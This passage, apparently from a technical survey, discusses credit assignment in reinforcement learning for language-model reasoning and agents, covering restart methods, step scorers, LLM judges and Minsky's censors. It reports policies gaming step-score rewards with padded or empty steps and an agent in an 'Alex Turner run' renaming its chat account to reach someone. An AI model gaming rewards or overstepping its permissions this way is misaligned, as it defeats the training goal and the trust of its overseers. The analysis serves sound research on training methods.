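Sampling nine continuations from every boundary takes too much compute when solutions run to thousands of tokens, so SPO builds a tree for these. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 complete rollouts per question. A segment's value is the average reward of the rollouts that pass through it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of all six segments that start from the same point.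 That average is also the estimated value of the text before the segment, so the credit is again a change in value.

The tree saves work because rollouts share their openings and the model trains on every branch with nonzero credit. If a full solution takes 2,000 tokens, generating the tree takes about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate rollouts. SPO spreads each question's rollouts over eight training iterations to keep the model from overfitting to a few questions.

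Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way, with a limit of 2,000 tokens per solution and later 4,000. They then tested it on 500 MATH problems with different limits:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's advantage over GRPO almost disappears when the token limit is generous. SPO seems mainly to have taught the model to reach answers in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. The GRPO runs in this comparison also lacked the mask, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tree.

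### RRPO and SRPO: restarting from one point in a failed rollout

Restarting from a single point takes less compute. *Credit Assignment with Resets* introduces two methods that do this with a failed rollout. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a thought from the failed rollout at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its failed reasoning and asks for the number of the first wrong thought. Both then restart from just before the chosen thought and sample four continuations. The trainer combines these with four ordinary rollouts from the prompt and scores each sample against the average of its own group of four.

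(The ordinary group isn't quite a fair sample. The trainer sets aside the first failure to restart from, which makes the remaining rollouts look too successful. If the model really succeeds half the time, about 62% of the group will succeed.)

The four continuations share all the text before the restart, so differences between their results must come from what follows the restart. Their average reward estimates the value at the restart, which is a better baseline for the continuation than the average for the whole task. But every token within a continuation still gets the same credit.

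The trainer masks the shared text, or prefix, so this group has no effect on it. Without the mask, the credit on the prefix wouldn't cancel exactly, because tokens in shorter rollouts count for more. Masking also leaves fewer tokens to average over, so each remaining token has more weight. In a run on programming problems, tokens in the continuations typically had about 1.2 times the weight of those in ordinary rollouts.

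SRPO leaves the failed rollout out of the update, so it doesn't directly penalise the thought that the model identified as wrong. It makes that thought less likely only if the model writes something similar in a new continuation that fails while another succeeds.

### Why the choice of restart point should matter

The paper's theorem concerns an idealised version of these methods based on conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002. That algorithm samples states, tries actions there, estimates their advantages and shifts the policy slightly towards the best ones. The theorem calls a state improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the share of visited states that are improvable. If there is almost nothing to gain elsewhere, the guarantees are:

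| Where the algorithm restarts | Samples needed | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Any visited state | N₀/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8HR) |
| Improvable states only | N₀/τ² | τ²p/(16HR) |

H is the number of steps, R is the largest possible reward per step, and N₀ is the same in both rows. If one state in ten is improvable, targeting the improvable states takes a hundredth as many samples and guarantees five times as much improvement.

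The targeted algorithm needs fewer samples because its signal is stronger. Averaging over all visited states shrinks an advantage of τ to τp but leaves the noise the same, and detecting a signal a tenth as large takes 100 times as many samples. The targeted algorithm also improves the policy more per update, because it doesn't change the policy in other states and so can safely take a larger step.

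The theorem assumes an oracle that always recognises an improvable state. Its count includes only full runs, not the roughly 1/p low-compute checks needed to find each such state. N₀ grows with the number of possible actions, and a language model has an enormous number of possible thoughts, so we can't use the theorem to predict how many rollouts the model needs. The theorem does give a good reason to expect SRPO to beat RRPO if the model can find its own mistakes.

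### How well self-chosen restarts worked

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems. Each method had three training runs, with about eight rollouts per problem. The tests covered ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, strategy and common sense. SRPO had the best average on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO.

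The gains were largest on questions far from the training data. With Qwen, SRPO scored 45.5% on physics questions against 26.9% for GRPO, and 80.6% against 66.1% on commonsense questions. On olympiad problems, SRPO scored 25.5%, GRPO 25.0% and the untrained model 26.0%. The paper interprets the gains elsewhere as generalisation. But since olympiad scores stayed flat, the training may have helped in some simpler way, such as by making the model finish its answers in the expected format. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO on physics and 16.7 for GRPO on common sense.

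On 383 programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster, and its final pass rate was higher. It generated 8% more tokens than GRPO, but training took 1.5 times as long because the model has to finish and diagnose a failed rollout before it can restart. If "faster" refers to the number of updates, SRPO was 1.3 to 2 times faster in training time. The evaluation reused the training problems with different unit tests, so it doesn't measure performance on new problems.

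An audit of the programming run compared the steps the model chose to restart from with the first errors identified by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the restarts were at or before the first error. Of those, 28.7% led to at least one success in four continuations, compared with 16.3% of restarts that kept the error. Diagnosis took almost no compute, since 98% of the model's replies were just a step number.

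Most restarts still gave the model nothing to learn from. At the first update, only 3.9% of continuations succeeded, and all four continuations had the same result in 87.5% of groups. By the eleventh update, these figures had improved to 12.5% and 65.6%.

### InT: replacing the wrong step

Restarting helps only if the model sometimes does better the second time. Yang and colleagues tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times each. In InT, short for Intervention Training, the model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes a single replacement step. Yang and colleagues then ran the model 32 times from several starting points:

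| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 29 |
| After a replacement step, written without the reference solution | 47 |
| After a replacement step, written with the reference solution | 80 |
| After a replacement step from a 30-billion-parameter model | 101 |

Removing the error barely helped. The model would probably have failed anyway, so measuring the change in value would assign almost no blame to the first error. SRPO would get little training signal from these problems, even if it located every error correctly. Solving them took a better step than the model was likely to write by itself, and the reference solution helped it produce one.

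Yang and colleagues also report that the replacement step raised the average success rate 22-fold, from 0.0713% to 1.56%. The lower figure can't be right if it covers the same runs. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes in 10,688 runs, or 0.27%, so the increase was at most about sixfold. The counts of solved problems are safer to rely on.

InT trains the model to imitate the text before the error followed by the replacement step. It discards replacements that contain the final answer and keeps only those that led to at least one success in 32 continuations. This left 1,076 examples from about 4,500 hard problems. A model trained this way solved 202 of 235 test problems. Leaving out the text before the error reduced that to 162, probably because the model then started its solutions differently and the replacement step no longer applied. Including the successful continuation reduced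 it to 111. Yang and colleagues suspect that copying complete solutions makes the model explore less.

After further training with GRPO, the model's accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench was about 14 points higher than the original model's. However, the test used only 40 of the benchmark's problems, and some of the gain may come from GRPO. InT also needs a worked solution for each problem, while the other methods here need only a way to check the answer.

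### What re-running can establish

Zhang defines the causal credit of a step as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and an alternative:

$$\Delta_u(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a}) - R(\tau^{u\leftarrow a'}) \;\big|\; z \text{ matched},\; a' \sim q,\; \rho\big]$$

Here u is the step, a is the action taken there, and a′ is an alternative drawn from a distribution q. Both rollouts start from the same state z and follow the same protocol ρ, which covers the model that continues the reasoning, the length limit, the checker and the sources of randomness.

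A step's credit therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the model that continues from it. In the X/Y problem, X gets a credit of +0.25 compared with the model's average choice and +0.5 compared with Y. A stronger model might finish either approach every time, and then choosing X would get no credit. In InT's test, the first error barely lowers the chance of success compared with the model's own next attempt, but lowers it a lot compared with the replacement step. All of these values are correct, so a claim about a step's credit should specify both the alternative and the model.

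Zhang's first result is that re-running measures this quantity without bias if the trainer restores the same state before trying each action and both branches follow the same protocol afterwards. Restoring the state is fairly easy for a model that reasons alone in text, because the text is nearly the whole state, but feeding text back to a model can give slightly different results from resuming the original computation. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to see how much they differ by chance.

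Running an agent again from an earlier step requires restoring its environment as well as the text. In the Alex Turner run, a trainer could delete the renaming step from the transcript and run the agent again, but the account on the chat server would still have the wrong name. The new run would start from a state the original agent never faced.

Zhang's second result shows how badly a trainer can go wrong without restoring the state. Suppose an agent sees one of two versions of a web page, each half the time, and clicks the left button on version A and the right button on version B. The log records the clicks and the results but not the page, and every rollout succeeds. There are two possible explanations:

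- The left button works on both versions, and the right button works only on B. Always clicking left would succeed every time and always clicking right half the time, so left is better by 50 percentage points.
- The right button works on both versions, and the left button works only on A. Now right is better by 50 points.

Both explanations produce the same log, so no analysis of the log, however large it is, can determine even whether clicking left deserves positive or negative credit. The trainer could find out by restoring each version of the page and trying both buttons. If that is impossible, the log has to record everything that influenced both the click and the result, and include both clicks on each version of the page.

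## Predicting a step's contribution with value estimates and step scorers

Running the model again from every step takes a lot of compute, and a trainer often can't restore an agent's environment to its earlier state. Other methods instead predict how much each step contributed, either by learning from past rollouts or by asking a model to grade the steps directly. With both approaches, the policy doesn't have to write new continuations during training.

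### Passing credit backwards

In the 1980s John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, a way to assign credit in programs made of many if-then rules. Each rule had a number called its strength. Rules that matched the current situation bid a fixed fraction of their strength for the right to act. The winner's strength fell by the amount of its bid, and the strength of the rule whose action had created the situation rose by the same amount. Only the last rule in the chain received the reward directly.

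Suppose that rules A, B and C always act in that order, that each bids 10% of its strength, and that success pays 50:

| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two runs | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After three runs | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

Credit moves back one rule per run. All three strengths eventually settle at 500, where each rule gives up 50 and receives 50. But a useless rule that always acted between A and B would also settle at 500. Strength therefore resembles the value of a partial rollout, because it measures how promising the point reached is rather than what the last rule added.

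Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, estimates the value of states and uses the differences between them:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

α is the learning rate, r is any reward that arrives between the two states, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error. If the value estimates are right and γ is 1, this error's average is the advantage of the action. In the X/Y problem, X again gets +0.25, while a useless step gets zero because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

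PPO uses this kind of error, with values estimated by a second network, the critic. Each estimate learns from the next one, so a late reward takes many updates to affect the estimate for an early step, and mistakes in later estimates spread to earlier ones. Discounting reduces the noise but also removes most of the credit from distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

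### Finding the step that mattered

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network on complete rollouts to predict the final reward from the sequence so far, then rewards each step with the change in that prediction. This avoids passing credit back one step at a time. Suppose an agent picks up a key, walks for 50 steps and opens a door for a reward of 1. If the prediction jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the agent picks up the key, that action gets 0.8 immediately and the walking gets nothing. Ielanskyi and colleagues explain that in the ideal case, the expected future reward after each step is zero, because the agent has already received everything it could expect. The redistributed rewards still add up to the original reward, so the best policy stays the same.

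However, the network learns what correlates with success, which may not be what causes it. If good agents also tend to check the map, checking the map may earn credit even if it doesn't help them succeed.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), start from the outcome and ask how much more likely a given action made it. Their method, COCOA, gives action a in state s the coefficient

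$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

where u is the rewarding outcome, π is the probability the policy gave the action beforehand, and p is the probability that the agent took the action, given that u followed. In the X/Y problem, three quarters of all successes begin with X, so X's coefficient is 0.75/0.5 − 1 = +0.5 and Y's is −0.5. Since half of all rollouts succeed, X's average credit is +0.25, its true advantage. Every success now raises X and lowers Y, including a success that began with Y, which removes much of the luck from the estimate.

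The trainer has to learn p, and the outcome description u must not be too detailed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, using the final state as u reduces the method to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with uniform credit. In text, every sequence of tokens is a different state, so a language model would need a coarser outcome, such as "the answer was right". The experiments used small environments with few possible actions, so they don't show how well a trainer could learn p for language.

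### Step scorers

Process reward models, or step scorers, often grade each step on a scale from 0 to 1. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared step labels with answer labels on grade-school word problems. Both kinds of label led to similar final-answer accuracy, but correct reasoning required step labels or a reward model that approximated them. Their best system reduced the share of correct-answer solutions with reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%.

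Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained a scorer on these labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

Math-Shepherd (2023) replaced the human labels with labels based on continuations. A model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. A scorer then learns to predict these labels, so the trainer generates the continuations once instead of at every update. Training with the scorer raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

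The one-in-eight rule is generous, giving a step a "good" label 57% of the time even when the model succeeds from it only 10% of the time. The labels also mean something different from human ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scorers that predict whether a step is correct from scorers that predict whether it will lead to a right answer. For example, restating the problem is a correct step that adds nothing, and a slip does little harm if the model usually notices it.

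### Why DeepSeek dropped them

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 listed step scorers among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. First, general reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, once a learned scorer supplies the reward, the policy finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find step scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but judged that their benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the compute.

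*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast with a single scorer, trained by the team on PRM800K. When the scorer picked the best of 1,024 solutions to MATH problems, accuracy was 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. When the sum of its scores was the training reward, training collapsed by step 25. A fixed set of solutions contains few that the scorer overrates, but training on its scores makes such solutions more common with every update.

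### How a policy exploits step scores

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added step scores to the usual reward for a right answer and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH. The model was less accurate than one trained with only the right-answer reward. Its solutions filled up with short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the scorer rated at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146 in one example.

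Some made-up scores show why this pays. Suppose the model can add steps that restate the problem, each scoring 0.95:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, with ten restatements | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, then 0.95 ten times | 11.0 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Ten restatements and no solution | 0.95 ten times | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

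Under the sum, a wrong solution with padding scores far higher than a correct one, and an extra point for the right answer wouldn't change that. The average is harder to exploit, but padding still brings the wrong solution almost level with the correct one. The scorer's labels are accurate, since the restatements contain no errors, but rewarding correctness is a mistake when the aim is progress. Credit based on the change in value would give each restatement roughly zero.

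Gao and colleagues propose two fixes, Clip and Delta, both of which kept training stable. Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above zero to zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. Delta uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, so most of the scores cancel when the rewards are added up, and extra steps can't raise the total without limit.

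PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the minimum. If r₁ to rₙ are the step scores and w is the position of the worst step, the return for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

In the wrong solution above, the first two steps get 0.2 and the third gets 0. Ten restatements at the end get nothing and leave the other returns as they were. (The actual code uses a smooth version that puts most of the weight on the lowest score. With their settings, the padding raises the total from 0.224 to 0.228.)

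One of their training examples was a wrong solution that began with three planning steps. Summing gave the first planning step a weight of +2.54, so training would have encouraged planning without solving. The minimum rule gave every step a negative weight, with the most negative at the first wrong step.

The minimum rule can't prevent the failure in the last row of the table, because a response with only safe steps gets the highest minimum score even if it doesn't solve the problem. Around training step 270, models trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows.

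Cheng and colleagues prevented this by adding known answers for a tenth of the problems. They report that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixture averaged 53.3% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for step scores alone and 48.3% for answers alone. Most of the mixture's lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it solved 33 of 40 problems and the other two each solved 24. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages were within about a point of each other. The results with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing, because the mixture beat answers alone on four benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

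The better-supported gain is faster learning. With step scores, the model reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps.

### Using the model's own probabilities

If a step helped, the model should assign the correct answer a higher probability after the step than before it. A trainer can check this without a separate scorer, because a language model can compute the probability of a given answer without generating any text.

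ACPO, from Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, splits a solution at words such as "thus" and "however" when they are among the 5% of tokens where the model was least certain. It then compares the model's score for the answer Y with and without each step:

$$C(S_i) = L(S_1,\dots,S_i,Y) - L(S_1,\dots,S_{i-1},Y)$$

The extra credit for a step is the rollout's advantage multiplied by C and by a factor that depends on the model's uncertainty. In successful rollouts, this factor favours important steps where the model was unsure, which keeps the model trying different approaches. ACPO averaged 51.4% accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for GRPO. But ACPO also trained in two stages and used extra examples that began partway through successful solutions to hard problems. Luo and colleagues didn't test the credit rule without these changes, so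 the rule may explain little of the gain.

RREDCoT, by Ielanskyi and colleagues, adapts RUDDER to chains of thought. At the end of each segment it computes R, the probability of the reference answer if the model stopped thinking there, and v, the probability of a reference solution from that point. The segment's share of the reward is proportional to

$$(R_{t+1}-R_t) + (v_{t+1}-v_t)$$

Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions of up to 25,000 tokens. RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of five benchmarks, with 90.8% against 85.0% on AIME 2024, but did slightly worse on AIME 2025, with 58.3% against 60.0%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these gaps amount to fewer than two problems. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training with GRPO. Using continuations would still take far more, since measuring values that way for 30 AIME problems,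 with up to 40 segments each, took 100 GPU-hours.

RREDCoT needs a reference solution, and it can misjudge a rollout that takes a different valid route. Good steps on that route may make the reference solution less likely, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could then be "nonsensical".

Failed rollouts are also a problem for both methods because, as written, they multiply a step's share by the rollout's advantage, which is negative after a failure. If the shares reflect progress towards the right answer, the most helpful steps in a failed rollout get the largest penalty. The formula makes sense for failures if the shares instead reflect progress towards the model's own wrong answer, because the steps that led to that answer are then penalized most. Ielanskyi and colleagues used the model's own answers in a smaller experiment, with mixed results.

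### Asking a general model about each step

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a scorer that nobody trained for the task. Jev 1.13 is a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. After each rollout it receives the log, including whether the agent succeeded, and one question per step: did this step make progress toward completing the task? The trainer turns the answer p into a credit and adds it to the usual advantage:

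$$A = A_{\text{RL}} + w\,\frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the group of rollouts, and w sets the weight of the credit. Each credit applies only to its own step, so a safe step doesn't add reward to earlier steps. A step with an average score gets zero credit.

Fan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They added the scores to GRPO and to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already give step-level credit by comparing rollouts that pass through the same state. The table shows success rates:

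| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with step scores | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with step scores | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over GRPO are large, and on ALFWorld they appeared in all three training runs. They are smaller, between two and seven points, when the scores are added to a method that already has step-level credit. Most of the WebShop test goals also occurred in training, but the scores still raised GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0% on goals the agent had never trained on, based on one run with the scores and one without.

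Fan and colleagues also tried a simpler, hand-written rule that gave 0 to steps that were invalid, repeated or had no effect, and 1 to all others. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11.7% of validation episodes, compared with 32.0% for plain GRPO and 71.1% with Jev's scores. Gao and colleagues found the same exploitation with written steps instead of actions.

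Jev's scores also caused a problem at first by training the agent to browse instead of buy. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases on WebShop scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Each score was reasonable on its own, but together they discouraged buying. In a pilot run, the agent's purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three updates. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with other purchases, and by reducing w from 1 to 0.3.

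The title overstates a result from one small policy and two benchmarks. The method needs no step labels, but someone still has to define progress. The ALFWorld question lists which moves count as useful, and Fan and colleagues chose the WebShop question from four versions. Writing a one-paragraph question is still much easier than labelling 800,000 steps.

### What speaks for a prediction

The clearest advantage of predicting a step's contribution is its low cost. VinePPO samples dozens of continuations for each training rollout, whereas Jev scored all 128 rollouts of an ALFWorld update in about ten seconds for $0.12. Scoring took less than 2% of the training time, and the runs finished sooner than plain GRPO runs because the agents learned to complete tasks in fewer steps. Prediction is also possible when the trainer can't restore the environment to an earlier state.

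The drawback of predicting a step's contribution is bias. Suppose a scorer is always 0.05 too high on a certain kind of step, while a measurement from nine continuations has no bias but a standard error of 0.17. For a single step, the scorer is usually closer to the true value. Over about a dozen such steps, the average of the measurements is about as accurate as the scorer, and over 100 its standard error falls to 0.017. The scorer is still off by 0.05, and the policy may learn to write more of the steps the scorer overrates. Zhang therefore treats critics, step scorers and judges as proxies for a step's causal effect unless someone has checked them against continuations or a similar test.

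This check matters more on unfamiliar tasks. Liu and colleagues report that many scorers become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Measured values don't have this problem, since they come from the task's own results. But if nearly every continuation fails on a new task, good and bad steps get about the same low value.

A prediction can still help when every rollout fails. In the first ALFWorld update, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of the 16 task groups. In those groups, 21% of all steps went somewhere new or opened or handled an object, compared with 93% of the steps in the top tenth by Jev's scores. Early in training on a hard task, a rough prediction may therefore be more useful than an unbiased measurement. Once the model sometimes succeeds, a trainer can check the scores against continuations run from a small sample of steps.

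## Suppressing the thoughts that came before a failure

Once a trainer has decided which step to blame for a failure, it can then teach the agent not to think that way again. Marvin Minsky, who had described the credit assignment problem in 1961, developed this idea in writings from 1980 to 2005. He thought that much of what experts know is "negative expertise", or knowledge of what not to do and what not to think. For example, Minsky (1994) observed in *Negative Expertise* that jumping out of the window never occurs to someone leaving a room, so they spend no time rejecting the idea.

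### Correctors, suppressors and censors

*From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, describes three mechanisms that protect you from a flame. A corrector interrupts you when your hand is already moving towards the flame. A suppressor blocks the movement while you are still considering it. A censor acts earlier, so that putting your finger in the flame never occurs to you.

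In the Alex Turner run, a corrector would have stopped the agent halfway through renaming its account. A suppressor would have rejected the plan to rename the account. A censor would have acted when the agent first needed to reach Alex, steering it to the staff directory before it planned the renaming.

Correctors and suppressors slow a person down, because after each veto the person has to think of something else. A censor avoids the delay by redirecting the line of thought while other options are still open. Minsky suggests this is one reason some experts are so fast.

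Minsky (1980) had sketched how to build a censor 25 years earlier, in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*. The paper contrasts two commands, "Stop thinking that!" and "Don't even think that!" A mechanism for the first is easy to start designing, because it only has to stop the bad thought once it occurs. A mechanism for the second has to recognise precursors, the states of mind that come before the bad thought. It needs a short-term memory of what just happened and a long-term memory for the precursors it has learned.

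A precursor usually leads to several options, and Minsky's censor blocks only one of them. In a failed rollout, the steps before the first error are precursors of that error, but they are also sound. Penalising this whole prefix would discourage good reasoning, whereas the censor uses the prefix to recognise the situation and blocks only the wrong step that follows.

Minsky also proposed dividing the mind into two parts. The A-brain senses and acts on the world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on the A-brain. Without understanding the task, the B-brain can notice that the A-brain is repeating itself or making no progress, and make it try something else. A monitor like this could have ended the 81 turns of waiting in the Alex Turner run without knowing anything about the office. It would probably have missed the decision to rename the account, which looked like progress.

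### What censors cost

The main drawback of censors is how much memory they need. The further back a censor acts, the more routes lead to the unwanted thought, and *27.3 Censors*, a section of Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, argues that the memory required grows exponentially. If each state of mind can follow from ten others, a censor that acts one step ahead has to recognise ten precursors, and one that acts three steps ahead has to recognise a thousand.

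A neural network could save memory by recognising a feature that many precursors share instead of storing each precursor. But harmless states may also have that feature, and the censor would then interfere with them.

Censors would not be enough even with unlimited memory. Minsky points out that solving a complex problem also takes a positive plan, because knowing what to avoid doesn't tell you what to do. In Yang and colleagues' InT experiment, for example, removing the model's first error barely helped, while supplying a better step helped a lot.

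Censors can also block good ideas. A rough plan always has faults, and a mind with too many active censors would reject it before working out the details. Minsky proposes switching most of them off while generating ideas, switching many back on to examine the results, and then choosing one idea to pursue. He suspects that people often go through this cycle too quickly to notice.

In *From Pain to Suffering*, an imaginary student asks why the brain can't just break the connections that led to a mistake. Minsky answers that you would lose the chance to find out what went wrong, and that other behaviour may depend on the same connections. He prefers to leave an established skill alone and add a censor that suppresses it in the conditions where it fails. A policy-gradient penalty is closer to the student's proposal. It changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, although training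 on a broad mix of tasks should limit the damage.

All of this is conjecture, and Minsky explains that it is hard to test because knowledge of what not to think never appears in behaviour and people can't observe it in themselves. A trainer has a similar problem, because a rollout without a bad thought looks the same whether the model has learned to avoid the thought or just didn't happen to have it.

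### A useful thought that looks harmful

A censor also has to block the thought that caused the failure. In *Resourcefulness*, another 2005 draft chapter, Minsky imagines a child, Carol, who fails to move water with a fork and then succeeds with a spoon. If she smiled the first time and frowned the second, she could wrongly learn that "to fill a cup, it helps to frown". More practice would probably correct this mistake, since she will sometimes smile and succeed. Such mistakes are harder to correct when an irrelevant or even helpful thought regularly accompanies failure.

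Suppose an agent sometimes writes a warning remark, such as "this case may be an exception, so check it first". Hard and easy tasks are equally common. The remark appears in 90% of hard tasks and 10% of easy ones. It cuts the failure rate from 70% to 60% on hard tasks and from 20% to 10% on easy ones. In 1,000 tasks, the results are:

| Tasks | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
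| Hard, with the remark | 450 | 270 | 60% |
| Hard, without it | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Easy, with the remark | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Easy, without it | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| All, with the remark | 500 | 275 | 55% |
| All, without it | 500 | 125 | 25% |

The agent fails more than twice as often when it writes the warning, even though the warning helps on both easy and hard tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the agent writes the warning mostly on hard tasks, where it would often have failed anyway. A censor that blocked whatever tends to precede failure would block the warning, and the overall failure rate would rise from 40% to 45%. If the agent always wrote the warning, the rate would fall to 35%.

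Comparing rollouts on the same task, as GRPO does, corrects the mistake. On hard tasks, the average success rate is 39%. Rollouts with the remark succeed 40% of the time, so the remark gets an average credit of +0.01, while leaving it out gets −0.09. On easy tasks, the remark gets +0.09 and leaving it out gets −0.01.

The policy gradient would favour the remark on average even with a single baseline of 60% for all tasks. On hard tasks, the remark would then have an average advantage of −0.20, compared with −0.30 for leaving it out. The danger is greater when someone penalises thoughts that are common in failed rollouts, because those rollouts don't show how often the agent would have failed without those thoughts.

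The misleading pattern also shows up with much less data than the true one. The 30-point gap reaches two standard errors after about 20 tasks with the remark and 20 without. Detecting the 10-point benefit on hard tasks with the same confidence takes about 950 hard rollouts, because the agent leaves out the remark in only one in ten of them. About 360 are enough if the trainer restarts the agent at the point where the remark would come and includes it in exactly half the runs.

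Tallying thoughts within a single task can also mislead. If "hard tasks" in the example becomes "rollouts that already contain a mistake" and "easy tasks" becomes "rollouts that don't", the numbers stay the same, but the remark now looks harmful among rollouts on one task. The rollouts being compared have to start from the same point in the reasoning. Minsky similarly proposed finding what mattered through mental experiments in which a person varies the elements of what happened.

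### How people assign credit to their thoughts

In *The Challenge of Learning Adaptive Mental Behavior*, Hitchcock and Frank (2024) tested whether people learn the value of mental actions as easily as the value of movements. They showed people an abstract image that signalled which of two actions would be rewarded more often. In the mental version, people added or subtracted two numbers. Given 18 and 3, they typed 21 to choose addition or 15 to choose subtraction. In the motor version, they typed a pair of letters from the top or the bottom of the screen. Both versions used the same reward odds and required similar typing.

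People chose the better action less often in the mental version. The gap persisted in a later test without feedback, so slow initial learning was not the only cause. In a second experiment, people put letters in forward or reverse alphabetical order instead of doing arithmetic, and the result was the same. Hitchcock and Frank recruited 300 people for the two experiments and analysed data from 263 of them.

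In the best-fitting model, the gap comes from forgetting. After each trial, the learned values of actions the person hadn't just taken moved back towards a default. In the first experiment, the typical rate was 16% per trial for mental actions and 13% for movements. At those rates, after ten trials without practice, a person would keep about 17% of what they had learned about a mental action and 25% for a movement. But that difference could be due to chance, and a clear difference appeared only in the second experiment.

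The effect wasn't universal, since 33–39% of people did better with mental actions. The experiments also don't show what causes it. The mental operation may take up working memory that people need for assigning credit, or it may just put more time between the choice and the reward. The task was also much easier than real deliberation, because people knew that one of two operations was better, whereas after a real failure they have to search through everything they thought.

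There is stronger evidence that people give credit to things they know are irrelevant. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,176 people. In one version, a wizard bought coloured leaves that the wind blew to the left or right of the screen. People learned that only the colour mattered, and had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

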